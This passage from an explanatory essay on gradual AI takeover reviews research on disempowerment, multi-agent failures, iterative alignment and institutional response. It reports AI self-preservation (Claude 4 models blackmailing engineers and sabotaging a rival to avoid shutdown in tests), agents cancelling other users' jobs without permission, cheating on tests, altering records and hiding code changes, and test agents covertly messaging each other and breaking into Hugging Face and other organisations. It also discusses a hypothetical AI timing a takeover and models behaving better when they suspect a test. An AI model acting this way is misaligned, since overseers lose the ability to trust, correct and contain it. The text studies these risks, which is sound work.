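Critch's story doesn't explain in much detail why governments and the public become so weak. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the question of why economies, cultures and governments serve people. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. The second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people.

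In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, people will have less to spend, and companies will have less reason to make what they want. This could start before AI can do the work, because young people and employers have little reason to invest in skills that AI will soon replace.

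Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might stay rich while their share of economic power shrinks, and not notice the loss because the economy is growing. In the worse case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks very wealthy.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A harmful ideology can spread, but it tends to disappear if it ruins the community that holds it. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep an ideology going however much it harmed people. They could also test new messages much faster than people can learn to resist them.

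Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and this has helped ordinary people win schooling and political rights. States that rely on oil money need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position. Human soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and a dictator has to keep them reasonably content. An automated army might remove both limits.

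This can happen if companies and governments just keep choosing the cheaper or more effective option. AI systems don't have to scheme or work together, and no company or government has to want humans to lose power. This is another way for humans to end up in the position of Carlsmith's chimpanzees.

#### Objections and replies

People would presumably notice all this and try to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the institutions they would use are losing their reasons to help at the same time. Voters might ask the government to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

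Using one institution to repair another can also create a new weakness. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then have money again, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

This reply shows that the income would be less secure than wages, but not that people would lose it. Societies already support many people who don't work, such as pensioners. But pensioners can vote, and they have children and neighbours whose work is still needed. In a fully automated economy, people would have to rely mostly on the vote to protect their income.

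In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) expects that the government would have to respond if AI caused economic pain to most voters, at least as long as democracy survives, because few politicians in either American party are committed on principle to leaving everything to the market. He worries more about democracy itself. A government that wanted to go after its opponents would currently need human officials, and some of them would leak, blow the whistle or resign, while AI systems might do none of these things. Barak is more hopeful about the economy than Kulveit and colleagues are, but he shares part of their worry about the state.

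Shulman's argument about honest advisers applies here too. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough, because every system can do its job properly while society drifts out of human control. An adviser that cares about its owner's long-term interests would presumably mention the drift, but the warning only helps if the owner can act on it. A shopkeeper whose AI explains that human labour is losing its value can't do much about it alone and still has to keep the shop competitive.

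*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stalled at partial automation, while governments and companies still needed people for much of their work, people would keep a good deal of their bargaining power. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse only later, before the last tasks are automated. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence against the argument.

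### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Nobody can run these scenarios as an experiment, but researchers can test whether AI systems that behave well alone also behave well in groups.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of nine agents, a manager and eight programmers. Every agent ran on a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

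Those two goals were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending someone home cost $500, so the average cost per patient was at least $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, and a missed case meant the patient died.

Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single Mythos Preview agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. But better models do not always make worse teams. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

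Much of the trouble in the sepsis job came from diffusion of responsibility, which happens when each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Each programmer had one part to write. The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix it when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. They explained the recommender results much less well.

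The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety. This brought most teams close to or above the single agent's results. Giving the agents a group chat or having them review each other's work didn't reliably solve the problem.

#### When each agent works for a different person

The agents in that study shared a goal, unlike the rival companies in Critch's story. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that each worked for a different user but had to share a scarce resource. It compared these teams with a single agent that served every user, using up to five models from three developers and 77 scenarios. The results below are for Claude Opus 5 when team members could message each other.

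| What the users shared | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI jobs overnight | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code to a project | Value of merged work, compared with the best possible plan | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

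In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

When teams shared the overnight budget, many agents in the larger teams never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, at least 3.9 times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, so a group could do better even though some of its users lost work.

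In the group bookings, the user's request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading the message. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases unchanged, 46 percent succeeded, compared with 73 percent when they blocked the agent from ordering until it had read its messages. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate to 95 percent, well above the single agent's.

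#### From nine agents to a society

Both studies support Critch's general point that a group's behaviour can depend on how its members are organised, and that testing one agent may not predict it. They also show that changing the organisation can work.

The two studies are much weaker evidence that people will lose control of society. None of the agents gained lasting power or drove a rival out of business, and the researchers could stop them at any time. The failures were mostly neglect and poor coordination, which would also hurt the agents' owners and give them a reason to pay for repairs. Neither study included human teams, which also neglect shared problems. The comparison was with a single agent that had all the information, and no real society has such an agent.

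Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, asked groups of 50 GPT agents to choose between roads. A one-sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip led the agents to crowd onto one road, which raised their average journey from 64 minutes to 95. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 humans, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the humans 44. Similar AI systems can therefore make the same mistake without conspiring, though in this study the humans benefited.

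The remedies are also harder to use outside the laboratory. A researcher can appoint a safety lead or change the rules for every agent at once, but nobody has that authority over all the world's companies and armies. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a team lead won't always be available when different people's agents happen to interact.

### Many harms with no single cause

In July 2026, Barak guessed that if the arrival of AGI went very badly, it would most likely be through a "hot mess", his term for many smaller harms combining with no single event or cause to blame. He compared this to the First World War, in which several structural problems and one trigger led to a long global conflict that nobody had intended.

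In his example, people blame AI for heavy job losses, and public opposition slows the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most profitable customers, and inequality grows. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and takes new models off the market, leaving the best ones to the AI companies' own researchers and to national security agencies. China starts its own secret programme. Each side hears rumours about the other's progress, until one believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

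In this story, governments and companies take many of the steps out of fear. AI systems don't seize power, and misalignment plays only a small part. Barak thinks better alignment would still help by making events less volatile, but he also wants stronger defences against attacks and a wide distribution of AI's economic benefits.

His guess is hard to test, partly because he defines the hot mess as a catch-all for bad outcomes that don't fit his other categories, and a broad category is more likely than a narrow one. He is also guessing what failure would look like, not how likely it is. Barak calls himself an optimist and thinks the years after 2030 will more likely than not be very good for humanity.

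## Whether faults in weaker systems can be fixed before they become dangerous

If AI improves gradually, developers get a long series of systems to learn from. Barnett hopes people can fix faults as they come up, which depends on those lessons still holding for later, more powerful systems. But Yudkowsky and Soares think methods that seem to work on weak systems will probably fail on the first system able to take over, and that nobody will get the chance to correct that mistake.

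### The first system that could take over

In MIRI's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", because people can't learn from a failure that kills everyone. Scientists usually solve a hard problem by getting it wrong many times, and he thinks they could solve alignment the same way if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

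He agrees that people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems first. But developers can't train an AI by letting it kill its operators and then penalising it. They have to train it while it is too weak to do much harm, and its good behaviour then has to carry over to a situation where it could do a great deal of harm.

One reason fixing faults in weaker systems might not be enough is that some faults don't appear in those systems at all. An AI can't deliberately deceive its developers until it understands them fairly well. For lack of better information, Yudkowsky supposes that if the alignment problems of a superintelligence were listed in the order they appear, deception would come about halfway down the list. About half of the problems would then first appear after AI had started hiding things. Researchers can try to produce the later problems early in a laboratory, but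 they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them realistically, and find solutions that also work when the problems arise outside the laboratory.

Yudkowsky also argues that training corrects an AI's beliefs more reliably than its goals. False beliefs lead to bad predictions, which training penalises, but an AI with the wrong goal may behave perfectly in every situation its developers try, leaving nothing to penalise. MIRI usually compares this with human evolution. Human intelligence kept working far outside the environment it evolved in, and people used it to reach the Moon. But they also invented contraception to avoid having children, which is what evolution had selected for.

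Part of Yudkowsky's essay assumes abrupt progress. He expects that fast gains in ability will break many safety measures at about the same time, but gradualists can reject that. His other arguments would apply even if each system were only slightly better than the last, because one of them would eventually be the first able to take over.

In a 2025 comment to Boaz Barak, a gradualist, Yudkowsky distinguished between failures that people can observe and learn from and a failure that kills the observers. "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them," he wrote. The comment was on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Barak's response to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

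Another commenter quoted an example from the book's online supplement. Suppose you are considering making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first let him play dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. He might behave well in the town only because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job. Developers could try to fool an AI into thinking it had real power, but they would need to know that the trick affected it the same way a real opportunity would, and they couldn't test that in advance.

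A different commenter pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Conditions always change between a test and the real world, and most of the changes don't matter. Yudkowsky and Soares make a good case that the most important test comes last and that people can't repeat it. It is much harder to say how likely an AI is to fail that test. One person who defended their view in the discussion thought people might disagree about this simply because their intuitions differ.

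### Faults that trial and error doesn't find

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a different argument, most of which doesn't depend on a decisive moment. In most fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that if this process works for AI, humanity probably survives, so most worlds where AI kills everyone are ones where the process fails. A fast takeoff or deliberate deception could make it fail, but Wentworth is more interested in ordinary causes.

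He imagines a software executive who is worried about bugs and pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix a few bugs, but they also stop the software from displaying a message when it fails. The dashboard looks better every month while the customers' experience gets worse, and the executive can no longer see what needs fixing.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI, people rate an AI's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Wentworth thinks this removes some faults but favours any that the raters tend to overlook. The AI doesn't have to be clever or deceptive for this to happen, so it can begin with quite weak systems.

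He anticipates the objection that real companies reward people for hiding problems all the time, and humanity has survived. He replies that wiping out humanity was hard with 20th-century technology. People often learned about a hidden problem from the disaster it caused, and enough of them survived to respond.

A problem can also go unnoticed because nobody thinks to look for it, even when nobody is hiding it. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that can power a house. The design works perfectly and spreads around the world. Nobody asks the AI whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, though it would have said yes.

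Wentworth doubts that people can rely on an AI to tell them what to ask, because they may not be able to judge its answer. He gives the example of a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. To the lord, the process looks like a strange ritual with dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another that the ritual lets the enemy see his castle from afar. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which of them is right, and testing the powder himself would be dangerous.

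Leaded petrol is a real case of slow feedback. It made engines run more smoothly, and a short laboratory test would not have shown how the lead harmed people over decades. Wentworth also includes the problem from Part I of Christiano's story, in which people measure the wrong thing. Trial and error then improves whatever is measured, as it did with the crime figures in the imaginary city.

None of these failures requires a jump in capabilities. A gradual takeoff would help with a case like leaded petrol if it left enough years for the harm to appear. More time alone would not help the executive, who could watch a misleading dashboard indefinitely without noticing the problem.

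However, the executive could telephone some customers. Wentworth's argument is strongest where no independent check exists, but people usually have some checks, even if slow or incomplete. In practice, trial and error often finds some faults and misses others, whereas he writes as though it either works or fails. His argument is more useful to researchers for deciding where to look for danger than for estimating how much there is.

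*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply from October 2025, considers a more hopeful case, in which a fairly powerful AI already accepts correction in situations like those in its training. It asks whether careful developers could improve that AI step by step until it accepted correction in every situation. But it still says that trying to build a superintelligence that accepts correction would be reckless and would probably fail.

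### What each generation can teach about the next

Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares divide the world too sharply into before and after superintelligence. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he argues that AI will pass human level at different times in different skills, and that at every stage people will have better AI to defend themselves with. He expects more than one chance to get alignment right.

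In the book's story, an AI called Sable develops its own goals during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak doesn't believe that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after a run like that. He expects a long series of stages between current systems and anything like Sable. In hacking, for example, AI might first match a top expert, then a top team, and then the best government agencies. Developers could see at each stage which of their methods still worked.

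Barak also changes the story about Bob. In his version, many generations of Bobs start as interns and work their way up to managing other Bobs. One might become the real mayor of a town, and a later one might run a province. For the country to be surprised at the end, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly, even though none was perfect at anything else. Barak finds this very unlikely. If things go badly, he expects people to have "had many shots and missed them all".

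This is a reason to expect warnings, but Barak doesn't claim people will act on them. He wrote that he didn't expect alignment to succeed by default, and that people might explain away one failure after another as the failures grew.

#### An AI that waits

Barak's prediction depends on some misaligned systems misbehaving before they are strong enough to win. One commenter described a hypothetical AI that wouldn't. Its chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try once it thinks the chance is 23 percent. It seems perfectly safe for 22 days, even though its chance of success is rising steadily.

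In the commenter's example, a careful company might fool the AI into overestimating its chances by 5 percentage points. The AI would then make its attempt on day 18, when its real chance of success was 18 percent. If the attempt failed, the company would have caught a misaligned AI and could study it. But the company would still have to work out how to make the AI behave when its chances really were 23 percent or higher.

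Barak answered that there will be many copies of each AI, and several companies with similar systems, so some of the copies that try to escape will get caught even if each calculates its chances correctly. He also doubted that an early model would care only about taking over the world and identify so closely with later models that it would wait for them to do it.

That doubt is reasonable, because an AI whose successor will have different goals may have little to gain by waiting. It might act now on a 10 percent chance of success because it won't get a better one. Competition between misaligned systems could therefore produce warnings that a single patient system would not.

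The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered the case where the systems are loyal to each other instead. Suppose they can reliably hide their intentions once they reach a certain level of ability, but can only take over at a much higher level. Researchers can then study misaligned systems only below the first level, and their methods have to keep working up to the second. Gradual progress would take AI through every level in between, but researchers would learn nothing useful from the misaligned systems there. Greenblatt called his example relatively pessimistic. He expected that people probably could study such systems in advance but might do it badly, especially if AI was improving quickly and they were rushed.

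Daniel Kokotajlo also expected progress to be fairly continuous, but too fast for people to see many failures they could learn from. He didn't expect AI systems to take over their company's data centre and get caught even once before one of them succeeded. If he thought this would happen repeatedly, he said, he would expect several chances to learn.

#### Help from earlier systems

Gradualists also hope that each generation of AI will help people by checking the next and doing some of the alignment research. As Barak reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI will be either too weak to help much or too dangerous to trust. Barak thinks there is a range in between, where an AI is capable enough to help and safe enough to trust.

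The 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues that current models show "bounded misalignment". They make things up, disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, but their failures are usually related to the task. A model that cheats on a programming test is still trying to pass the test. Models generally don't pretend to do the work while pursuing an unrelated goal.

If that remains true, one AI can check another without both working towards the same hidden goal. If each AI checker misses 10 percent of bad actions and their mistakes are independent, three together would miss only 0.1 percent. Adding more checkers doesn't help if they are all secretly on the side of the AI they are checking. Barak adds that a checker with bounded faults doesn't have to be weaker than the system it checks, so people can use their best models as checkers.

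Barak points out that current models can already make long and difficult plans. One of OpenAI's models disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and even the summary of its reasoning was 125 pages long. So if ability alone produced scheming, some scheming should arguably have appeared by now. Barak acknowledges that some people think models are already scheming and hiding it well, and he doesn't rule out that scheming will emerge in more capable models.

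### Misalignment that grows or shrinks

*AI 2027* describes a series of numbered agents, each of which helps to build the next. For a period when AI does much of the work of improving AI, Barak suggests thinking instead of a single agent that changes continuously. How misaligned it is at any moment affects how misaligned it becomes. He finds it hard to believe that worsening faults and the repairs that remove them will balance exactly, so he expects misalignment to either grow or shrink.

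Suppose we could measure misalignment, and it started at 100 and changed by 10 percent with each generation of AI systems. After one generation, the growing and shrinking paths would be only 20 points apart, but after ten, misalignment would be about 259 if it grew and about 35 if it shrank. Both paths are smooth, so we can't infer from smooth change which one we are on.

Barak is optimistic that developers can reduce misalignment as AI becomes more capable. He thinks this will take investment and good execution more than new discoveries, but says it "remains to be seen".

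Misalignment could also level off without any lucky coincidence. For example, if developers remove a fifth of the existing faults in each generation, and each generation's new abilities add 2 faults, the number of faults will settle at 10 wherever it starts, because a fifth of 10 is 2. But a constant number of faults would become more dangerous as AI gained more power.

Misalignment could do more harm over time even as it shrinks. Barak warns that bounded faults can be extremely harmful once people rely on AI for important work. Suppose that with each generation, the rate of harmful mistakes falls by 10 percent but the number of important decisions people hand over to AI doubles. After ten generations, there would be about 357 times as many harmful mistakes (1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357). To keep the number from rising, developers would have to halve the rate each generation.

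Whether the risk falls with each new system matters a great deal once AI can take over, because people have to avoid catastrophe with every later system too. A commenter on Barak's 2025 post compared this to a repeated game that humanity can lose only once. If ten such systems each carry a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving all ten is about 60 percent. If the risk starts at 5 percent and halves with each system, the chance is about 90 percent.

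#### Apparent and real improvement

Kokotajlo mainly objected that nobody can measure misalignment directly. Tests catch some kinds and miss others, so each generation will probably look better than the last, whatever happens to the kinds they miss. In one illustration, half of the misalignment is visible and shrinks by 10 percent per generation, while the hidden half grows by 10 percent.

| | At the start | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
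|---|---|---|---|
| Visible misalignment | 50 | 30 | 17 |
| Hidden misalignment | 50 | 81 | 130 |
| Total | 100 | 110 | 147 |

Anyone who relied on the tests would see misalignment fall by about two-thirds, while the total rose by nearly half.

One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming expected roughly that, by default, the observed rate of misbehaviour would fall to zero and look like progress, as models became better at recognising tests and companies trained them against whatever misbehaviour they observed. Barak disagreed. He thought that if alignment failed, people would see bad consequences in the real world well before any model could take over.

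So it matters whether a repair that improves a test score also improves behaviour the test doesn't cover. Researchers can check this on existing models, and published several attempts in 2026.

### Repairs that carried over and repairs that didn't

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to repair a fault in Anthropic's models. In fictional tests, some of the Claude 4 models had sabotaged a competing AI's work or blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of these models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations. That had been enough when people mostly talked to models, but it didn't prepare the Claude 4 models to act on their own with email and other software. Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on what they had learned from the internet and fiction about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story.

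The good behaviour did not carry over to new conditions, which is a small example of the problem Yudkowsky describes. The case is also an example of what gradualists hope for, because the failure was harmless, Anthropic noticed it, and researchers could try different repairs.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to the tests. The results below are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

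| Additional training | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that training | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of examples in which an AI advises people about their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice examples worked surprisingly well, even though they were quite unlike the tests. In them, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it with them. These examples achieved the same result as the largest set of test-like examples with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and they led to better behaviour on a separate, broader assessment.

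The quality of the advice also mattered. Before training, Claude had rewritten it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time, barely less than with no extra training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent.

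Training on dilemmas like those in the tests was less reassuring, because it improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had none of it. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of fix risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it, the same problem Wentworth's software executive had.

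Some of the repairs in these experiments carried over to quite different situations, which is evidence that alignment training can fix more than the specific cases it targets. The results are much weaker evidence about a system that could take over, because the experiments used older models that had no such opportunity, and the researchers could check each repair with another test.

Other work at Anthropic suggests that good generalisation is not yet normal. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of its interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice examples, because they were the best of many sets that Kutasov and colleagues tried.

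New faults have also turned up since the blackmail results improved. In later case studies, Anthropic looked at AI agents in a wide range of simulated jobs and found them altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting on their behalf. Researchers found these faults by looking beyond the original tests.

### AI systems that repair other AI systems

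If AI can do alignment research, it might find fixes as quickly as new faults appear. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and willingness to help with harmful requests.

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain a small AI model. They tried to improve its scores on several public tests without making it noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could see and build on one another's results. Each method was limited to about half an hour of training on a single chip and could not involve copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

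The best-scoring method for each fault also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The repairs also helped models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly held up in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Using several tests at once seems to have made it harder to score well through a narrow trick.

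Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for the humans. The comparison was uneven because the humans had up to eight hours to submit an idea and could not improve it after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

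This is good evidence that AI can speed up repairs when people already know what the fault is and can measure it. But Yudkowsky and Wentworth worry about faults that nobody has thought to measure, or that a model is hiding. The larger model was also only 4.7 times the size of the small one, and it was not capable of taking over.

A related experiment bears more directly on the hope that each generation of AI can oversee the next. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. The agents did better than human researchers on this problem, which people will face if AI becomes more capable than they are.

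Research of this kind can be hard to check. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact. Each run of the agents produced a couple of hundred sets of proposed changes, full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. When told to raise a score, the agents sometimes cheated blatantly, and it was hard to predict when. In other cases, the score did not measure what the task was meant to achieve.

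*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that mistakes of this kind could be catastrophic even if no AI attempts sabotage. It considers a plan in which AI agents help write the safety case (the argument and evidence that a system is safe) for each new generation of AI. The agents gradually do more of this work, and take main responsibility for it once they are better than humans at every part. If their research contains errors that people can't spot, developers could conclude that a badly misaligned system is safe.

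Even if misalignment is bounded, agents doing their best to satisfy the people in charge could still produce a safety case that convinces those people for the wrong reasons. Gradual progress gives developers more opportunities to compare a safety case with what later happens, but this helps only if the errors have visible effects before the stakes become too high.

### Better test results and hidden faults

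Good test results are harder to interpret if the model's training data included descriptions of the test. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that had finished pretraining, the first stage of training, before Anthropic published its blackmail research. The pretraining data for those models could not have included the published scenarios, but the data for later models might.

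A model might also recognise a test it has never read about. It could then behave well because it has better values or because it has detected that it is being watched, and its score would be the same in either case.

Suppose an older model never suspects a test and misbehaves in 40 percent of scenarios, while a newer one misbehaves in 3 percent. If the newer model suspects a test in 80 percent of the scenarios and always behaves well in those, it must misbehave in 15 percent of the rest. That is still well below 40 percent, so the model might have improved a great deal, but by less than the overall results suggest. These numbers are invented, and suspecting a test may not change how a model behaves. To find out, researchers would have to observe the model when it did not suspect a test, which becomes harder as models get better at recognising tests.

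Barak also expects testing for scheming to become harder as models grow more capable and more aware of their situation. He wants developers to look for it throughout training, to improve their chances of catching it before a model is good at hiding it. Gradual progress helps with this only if models start scheming before they can hide it well.

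## Whether warnings make institutions act in time

Spotting a fault in a weak AI system helps only if people act on it. In 2026, several AI companies and a British government institute reported that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during tests, so there is now some evidence about how people respond.

### The hope that concern grows with the evidence

Shah expects people to fix the problems they can see because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI. Christiano made a similar argument in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, but added that a lot depends on how clear the evidence is. He thought developers who merely suspect that trial and error might fail would probably carry on with it. A good argument that it can't work would change their position considerably, and the stronger the argument, the more people could do about the problem. Christiano didn't expect the evidence to become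 quite that clear, but if humanity really was doomed, he expected the case to look much stronger than it did in 2019.

As Christiano understood them, MIRI's researchers thought the difficulty of alignment was already known, and so saw the failure to convince people as a bad sign. Christiano wasn't yet convinced himself, so he saw other people's doubts as little evidence of how they would react to a better case.

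Gradual progress should help, because many companies and governments see failures before one is fatal. Anthropic based its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy on roughly this hope, and recalled the reasoning when it introduced version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Once a model became dangerously capable, such as by being able to support the production of a biological weapon from start to finish, the company would add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade others to do the same. Some later safeguards would be too difficult for one company alone, but Anthropic hoped that by then the world would clearly see the dangers.

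### Why people might see a warning and carry on

The most familiar objection is that whoever stops first loses. Suppose racing is worth 10 to an AI company, but each company that races does harm *h* to each of the five companies in the industry, itself included, by making a disaster more likely. A company deciding alone gains 10 − *h* by racing, so it races as long as *h* is below 10. If all five race, each ends up with 10 − 5*h*, which is less than zero when *h* is above 2. So when *h* is between 2 and 10, all five companies race, even though each would be better off if none did.

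A frightening failure raises everyone's estimate of *h*, so even a fairly mild one might make companies want an agreement. Only a severe failure would make a company stop without an agreement. The same applies to countries, which is why Christiano expected states that slowed down sharply to fall behind.

Christiano also worried that people may not manage to respond until there is a clear warning shot. If they are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. Each quick repair also makes the technology look safer, so the first failure that nobody catches could be very large. Leaving small faults alone to frighten people would be a terrible policy. Publicizing near misses might help, because a near miss does little damage but can still persuade people who hear about it.

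Carlsmith objected to the moratorium Aschenbrenner hoped for, partly because it would be a lot to ask of a broad and profitable industry that also brings states power. He also thought the range of AI systems scary enough to cause a halt but too weak to take over "might be a narrow band".

Gradual progress means that AI will pass through a range of ability where a failure would bring a worldwide halt and AI could not yet take over, but it doesn't guarantee that a failure will happen in that range. Suppose the range runs from 60 to 70 on some scale of ability. AI would spend five months there if its ability rose by 2 points a month, but only one month if it rose by 10. An AI that could judge its own chances of taking over would also have reason to behave until it reached 70. Governments can widen the range by agreeing in advance on what would make them stop, since a smaller failure would then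 be enough.

### A dropped pledge and two suspended models

Anthropic weakened its policy before any of the year's break-ins became public. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", which is what the competition argument predicts.

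Anthropic gave another reason that has more to do with gradual progress. It had expected to recognise when its models crossed the danger levels, but found a "zone of ambiguity" instead. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. When each model is only a little better than the last, there may be no obvious time to raise the alarm.

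Anthropic had also found the US government slow to act. The company still thought government action was achievable, but "not something that is happening organically as AI becomes more capable".

The policy did lead Anthropic to build better filters against questions about weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union then began requiring companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. In the new version of the policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also sets public goals that it can miss without breaking a commitment, and promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

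The federal government then acted, but for a different reason. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late July, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

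So the US government could hold back a leading model within months of a warning, even though it had few published rules for doing so. The models' capabilities alarmed officials. The restrictions came before the public knew that AI agents had been breaking into companies on their own.

### Break-ins during tests

The most elaborate case was at OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces it to May, when agents that the company meant to keep apart began leaving each other messages in an internal store of software packages. They also found a way to reach the internet through the store. In July, OpenAI was testing how well agents could exploit software flaws, and some that were stuck used these messages to share discoveries and divide up the work. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers.

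Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents refused to join in on ethical grounds, and another had the same doubts but dropped them when a different agent posted "GO".

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during similar tests. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that included a fourth incident:

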